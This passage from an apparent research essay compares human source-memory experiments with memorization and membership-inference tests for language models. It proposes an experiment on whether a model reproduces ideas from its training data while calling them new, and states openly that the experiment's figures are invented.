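| --- | --- | --- |
| Is this word from A, from B or new? | "B" | 23% |
| The same, counting only words she calls old | "B" | 30% |
| All these words are old. Is this one from A or B? | "B" | 35% |
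| Is this word from A? | "No" | 47% |

In the third row, she has to name a speaker even for words she would have called new. In the last row, "no" covers both "B" and "new". Her memory is the same in every row, so we would learn almost nothing by comparing a person's error rate on one kind of question with a model's on another. The kind of question may also be one reason people credited fewer of their own words to their partner when Hollins and colleagues had them sort both people's words into columns.

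The multinomial model treats remembering a source as all or nothing, which is a weakness. *The role of recollection and partial information in source monitoring* (Hicks, Marsh and Ritschel) found that people often identified a source correctly when they had only a vague sense of knowing an item. Batchelder, Riefer and Hu (1994) had defended their model as a good approximation in *Measuring Memory Factors in Source Monitoring*, a reply to an earlier critic. *Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory* later compared Bayen and colleagues' version with a signal detection model in five experiments that varied people's biases, and found that both captured the biases about equally well. Either model is therefore a reasonable choice, and much better than counting raw errors.

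### The same arithmetic in memorization tests

Researchers who study extraction have arrived at nearly the same calculations.

| Recognition test | Memorization test |
| --- | --- |
| Studied item | Member of the training data |
| New item | Non-member |
| Criterion | Threshold for the suffix's probability |
| Hit rate | Share of members above the threshold |
| False-alarm rate | False-positive rate |
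| H − F | Calibrated memorization rate |

In the multinomial example, people call 76 percent of old words and 16 percent of new words old, and the difference is exactly D, or 0.6. That works because the example assumes that people recognize new words as new just as often as they recognize old ones. For a language model, it seems more natural to assume that members it has not memorized pass the threshold as often as non-members do. If M is the share it has memorized, then:

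H = M + (1 − M)F, so M = (H − F)/(1 − F)

When *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* tested OLMo 2 32B on 10-token suffixes with greedy decoding, H was 7.54 percent and F was 1.84 percent. Subtracting F from H gives 5.70 percent and the formula for M gives 5.81 percent, so the two methods differ little when false positives are rare.

The problem with Tim and John matters more. With greedy decoding, the hit rate minus the false-positive rate (H − F) is much higher for 10-token suffixes than for 50-token ones, but so is the false-positive rate. When the false-positive rates are equal, H − F is higher for the 50-token suffixes. This problem is easier to avoid with models than with people. A suffix's probability is a finely graded score, so researchers can set the threshold anywhere, whereas a person who answers only "old" or "new" gives one point on the ROC curve.

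Many studies of models report the area under this curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, counting ties as half. In a human experiment, this corresponds to accuracy when people see an old and a new item together and try to pick the old one.

Extraction tests correspond only to tests of item memory. Researchers apply a threshold to the model's probabilities and don't ask the model where anything came from, so the tests have no equivalent of d, the probability of knowing the source of a recognized item.

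### A proposed experiment

The design below is a proposal, and all of its results are invented.

Experimenters write 2,000 short ideas for solving practical problems, such as how a small museum could attract more visitors. They choose 1,000 at random to include in a model's training data and leave out the rest. Each included idea appears in several differently worded articles. Half of these ideas appear only in a made-up magazine, the *Harbour Review*, and the other half only in the *Orchard Gazette*.

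Randomly choosing which ideas to include solves the problem of finding good controls, because the included and excluded ideas are then equally easy to think of on average.

After training, the experimenters give the model a version of the generate-new task, asking for solutions that nobody has proposed before. Judges who don't know which ideas were included look for matches in the output and count each idea at most once. They find 60 of the 1,000 included ideas and 25 of the 1,000 excluded ones:

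excess = 60/1,000 − 25/1,000 = 3.5 percentage points

We would expect about 25 of the 60 matches, or 42 percent, even if the model had not trained on those ideas. The other 35 are the estimated effect of training on them. With samples of this size, the 95 percent confidence interval for the excess is roughly 1.7 to 5.3 percentage points. We can't tell from these counts which matches resulted from that training.

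Training a model on a thousand ideas for museums may also make it better at thinking of other ideas, including some of the excluded ones. So the experimenters train a second model without any of the magazine articles.

| | Included ideas found | Excluded ideas found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model trained on the articles | 60 | 25 |
| Model trained without them | 15 | 15 |

Of the 60 matches, about 15 would have appeared without any of the articles. Another 10 come from the model generalizing from articles about other ideas. The remaining 35 depend on articles about the ideas themselves. A single model can't provide this breakdown, because its 25 excluded matches combine prior knowledge with generalization from the articles.

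In a separate session, the experimenters show the first model all 2,000 ideas in neutral wording. The model has to label each one *Harbour Review*, *Orchard Gazette* or new.

| Actual source | "Harbour" | "Orchard" | "New" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Harbour Review* | 40% | 34% | 26% |
| *Orchard Gazette* | 34% | 40% | 26% |
| Excluded | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The model names the right magazine for only 40 percent of the included ideas. It calls 74 percent of the included ideas and 50 percent of the excluded ideas old, so D, the estimated share of included ideas it recognizes, is 0.24. It answers "Harbour" 6 percentage points more often for ideas from the *Harbour Review* than for those from the *Orchard Gazette*, so d, the estimated share of recognized ideas whose source it can identify without guessing, is 0.06/0.24 = 0.25. The experimenters should also have the model choose between one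 included and one excluded idea, to check that its preference for answering "old" has not distorted the estimate of D.

Together, the two sessions give the nearest equivalent of unconscious plagiarism. Suppose the model produced 60 included ideas and called 45 of them new, and produced 25 excluded ideas and called 20 of them new. The excess is 4.5 − 2.0 = 2.5 percentage points. It represents ideas that the model produced because it trained on them, but then called new. This may be an underestimate, since training can also help the model recognize ideas it would have produced anyway.

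### Delay, elaboration and instructions

The human experiments suggest three variations, each with a prediction that could fail.

For a language model, the closest equivalent to a delay is further training on other text. After a longer delay, the students in Hollins and colleagues' study still thought of most of their partner's words but were much worse at telling whose they were. If models behave similarly, d should fall faster than D, but if both fall together, the model is simply forgetting.

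To test the effect of elaboration, some training conversations could show the assistant improving some of the ideas. The source question would then need "I proposed this" as an additional answer. In Perfect and Stark's experiments, improving ideas made people claim more of them as their own, but did not make them repeat more when asked to generate new ones. If the model behaves the same way, it should give more false "I proposed this" answers for improved ideas, but not repeat them more often when asked for new ideas. The control condition would use paraphrases of equal length that add nothing to the idea.

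People plagiarize less when they attend to where their ideas came from. To test whether a model does too, the experimenters could ask for ideas in one group of sessions and, in another, for ideas that the model has checked against everything it knows. Suppose the first group produces 60 matches to included ideas and 25 to left-out ideas. If the second group produces 40 and 5, the excess is still 3.5 points, and the instruction has only made the model avoid obvious ideas. If it produces 35 and 25, the excess falls to 1 point, and the model is selectively rejecting ideas it trained on. A researcher who counted only matches to included ideas would see a drop in both cases and might credit both to source monitoring.

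### What researchers can already do

The Hubble models (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) are the most useful for this purpose. The team trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text with added book passages, biographies, conversations and exam questions. The team first removed 7,540 web documents that matched any of the added texts, then randomly assigned each added text to occur 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

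The table shows how well the best of four methods distinguished included from excluded texts in the largest model trained on the additions. The scores are areas under the ROC curve.

| Copies in training | Little-known books | Invented biographies | Exam questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

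A single copy left almost no detectable trace. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) cites these models to support the view that verbatim memorization requires substantial repetition. The proposed experiment would probably need at least 16 articles per idea, and even then the effect on the model's own suggestions could be small. If the true excess were 0.5 points instead of 3.5, the experimenters would need about 17,000 ideas in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. With 16 articles of 300 tokens for each included idea, the articles would total about 82 million tokens, close to the 80 million that Wei's team added.

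Wei and colleagues also tried something like the delay. When they added the texts only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorized them. When they added them only in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model trained on them throughout. These tests measured memory for the texts, so we don't know whether information about their sources fades faster than the texts themselves.

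One of the team's privacy tests comes close to a source judgement. The added conversations had random usernames, and the model had to choose which of ten usernames belonged to a person with a given set of traits. In the best case, with 64 copies of each conversation, the model was right 34 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. When the team gave the model the username and asked for the traits, it did little better than guessing. A source test should therefore include questions in both directions.

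The paraphrase condition is also feasible. The team trained further models on varied paraphrases of the biographies and some of the exam questions. When an attacker knew only a person's name, the larger of these models revealed personal details more accurately than one trained on many exact copies. But paraphrases of exam questions did not help the models answer the original questions. The question format also mattered. On one reading test, when the team presented questions as sentences to complete, a model did worse on those it had seen as multiple choice than on those it had never seen. Similarly, a model could learn an idea from a magazine article but never offer it when asked for suggestions, which the separate recognition test would help detect.

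Bordt and Pawelczyk show how to do this work with less computation. The Hubble project used about 200,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, which is a lot for one question about source memory, but Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments in a single training run and changed only 1.8 percent of its tokens. One of the ten trained the model on facts about invented people and things. Every 1,000 training steps, software measured how well the model had learned the facts and adjusted how often they appeared. After training, the model answered 25 percent of the questions about them correctly. The proposed experiment could use the same method to make ideas from both magazines similarly familiar to the model, so that a difference in d would not simply reflect a difference in D.

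They also offer a way to check for interference before the main run, which is to briefly continue training an existing model on the data for one experiment at a time and measure the effect on all the others. They found no significant interference, although the check did not suit the experiment on verbatim memorization. They did find links between standard exams using the same check. For example, training on the answers to one science test raised the model's score on a harder one by 6.2 percentage points. Ideas for attracting museum visitors may be linked in the same way, which is another reason to train the second model.

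Both projects inserted texts or facts, while the proposal requires ideas that don't depend on particular words. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a suitable method. A language model writes news articles, textbook passages and scripts that all assume the same invented fact, and software discards incoherent or irrelevant ones. For its main comparison, the study trained 25 models on 10,000 documents each, with one fact per model. It added this training to finished models, which is easier than inserting ideas into pretraining but less like the way a model normally encounters ideas.

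### Where the design falls short

Excluded ideas must also be absent from the rest of the training data. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) reports an experiment with image classifiers in which adding near-duplicates of a picture reduced the measurable effect of including the picture from 0.55 to 0.11. Looser variants reduced it by only 0.08. If a blog already proposes one of the excluded museum ideas, the model may learn it there, and the experiment will understate the effect of the articles. Wei's team could search for matching text, but no search reliably finds every statement of an idea.

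The result also depends on what the judges accept as a match. If they count "free entry on rainy days" as a match for "cheaper tickets in bad weather", both counts will rise, and the excess may change in either direction. The judges should agree on the criterion before they see any output, and the experimenters should report the results under a stricter and a looser one.

Even a clear result would apply mainly to ideas that appeared many times in a fairly small model's training data. It would be weak evidence about a chatbot that restates the argument of an obscure 1975 paper, since that paper may occur only once in the training data. It also could not show whether a commercial model had copied a particular idea, because nobody randomly assigned that idea to its training data.

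The source answers are the hardest part to interpret. A d of 0.25 would mean that the model's answers depend on which magazine published an idea, beyond what guessing explains. It would not show that the model retrieves a trace of the article as a person recalls a voice. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) compares how well people and a language model recognize studied pairs. When each member appeared in two pairs instead of one, people's recognition sensitivity (d′) fell from 3.92 to 2.45 and the model's fell from about 4.1 to 3.1. The paper notes that this similarity doesn't establish a common mechanism.

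A d near zero would also be ambiguous, because the model may have no information about the source or may have information that its answers don't reflect. To find out which, the experimenters could train a probe on the model's activations for half of the ideas and test whether the probe can identify the magazine for the other half. If the probe succeeds where the model's answers fail, the activations contain information about the source that the model does not use when asked.
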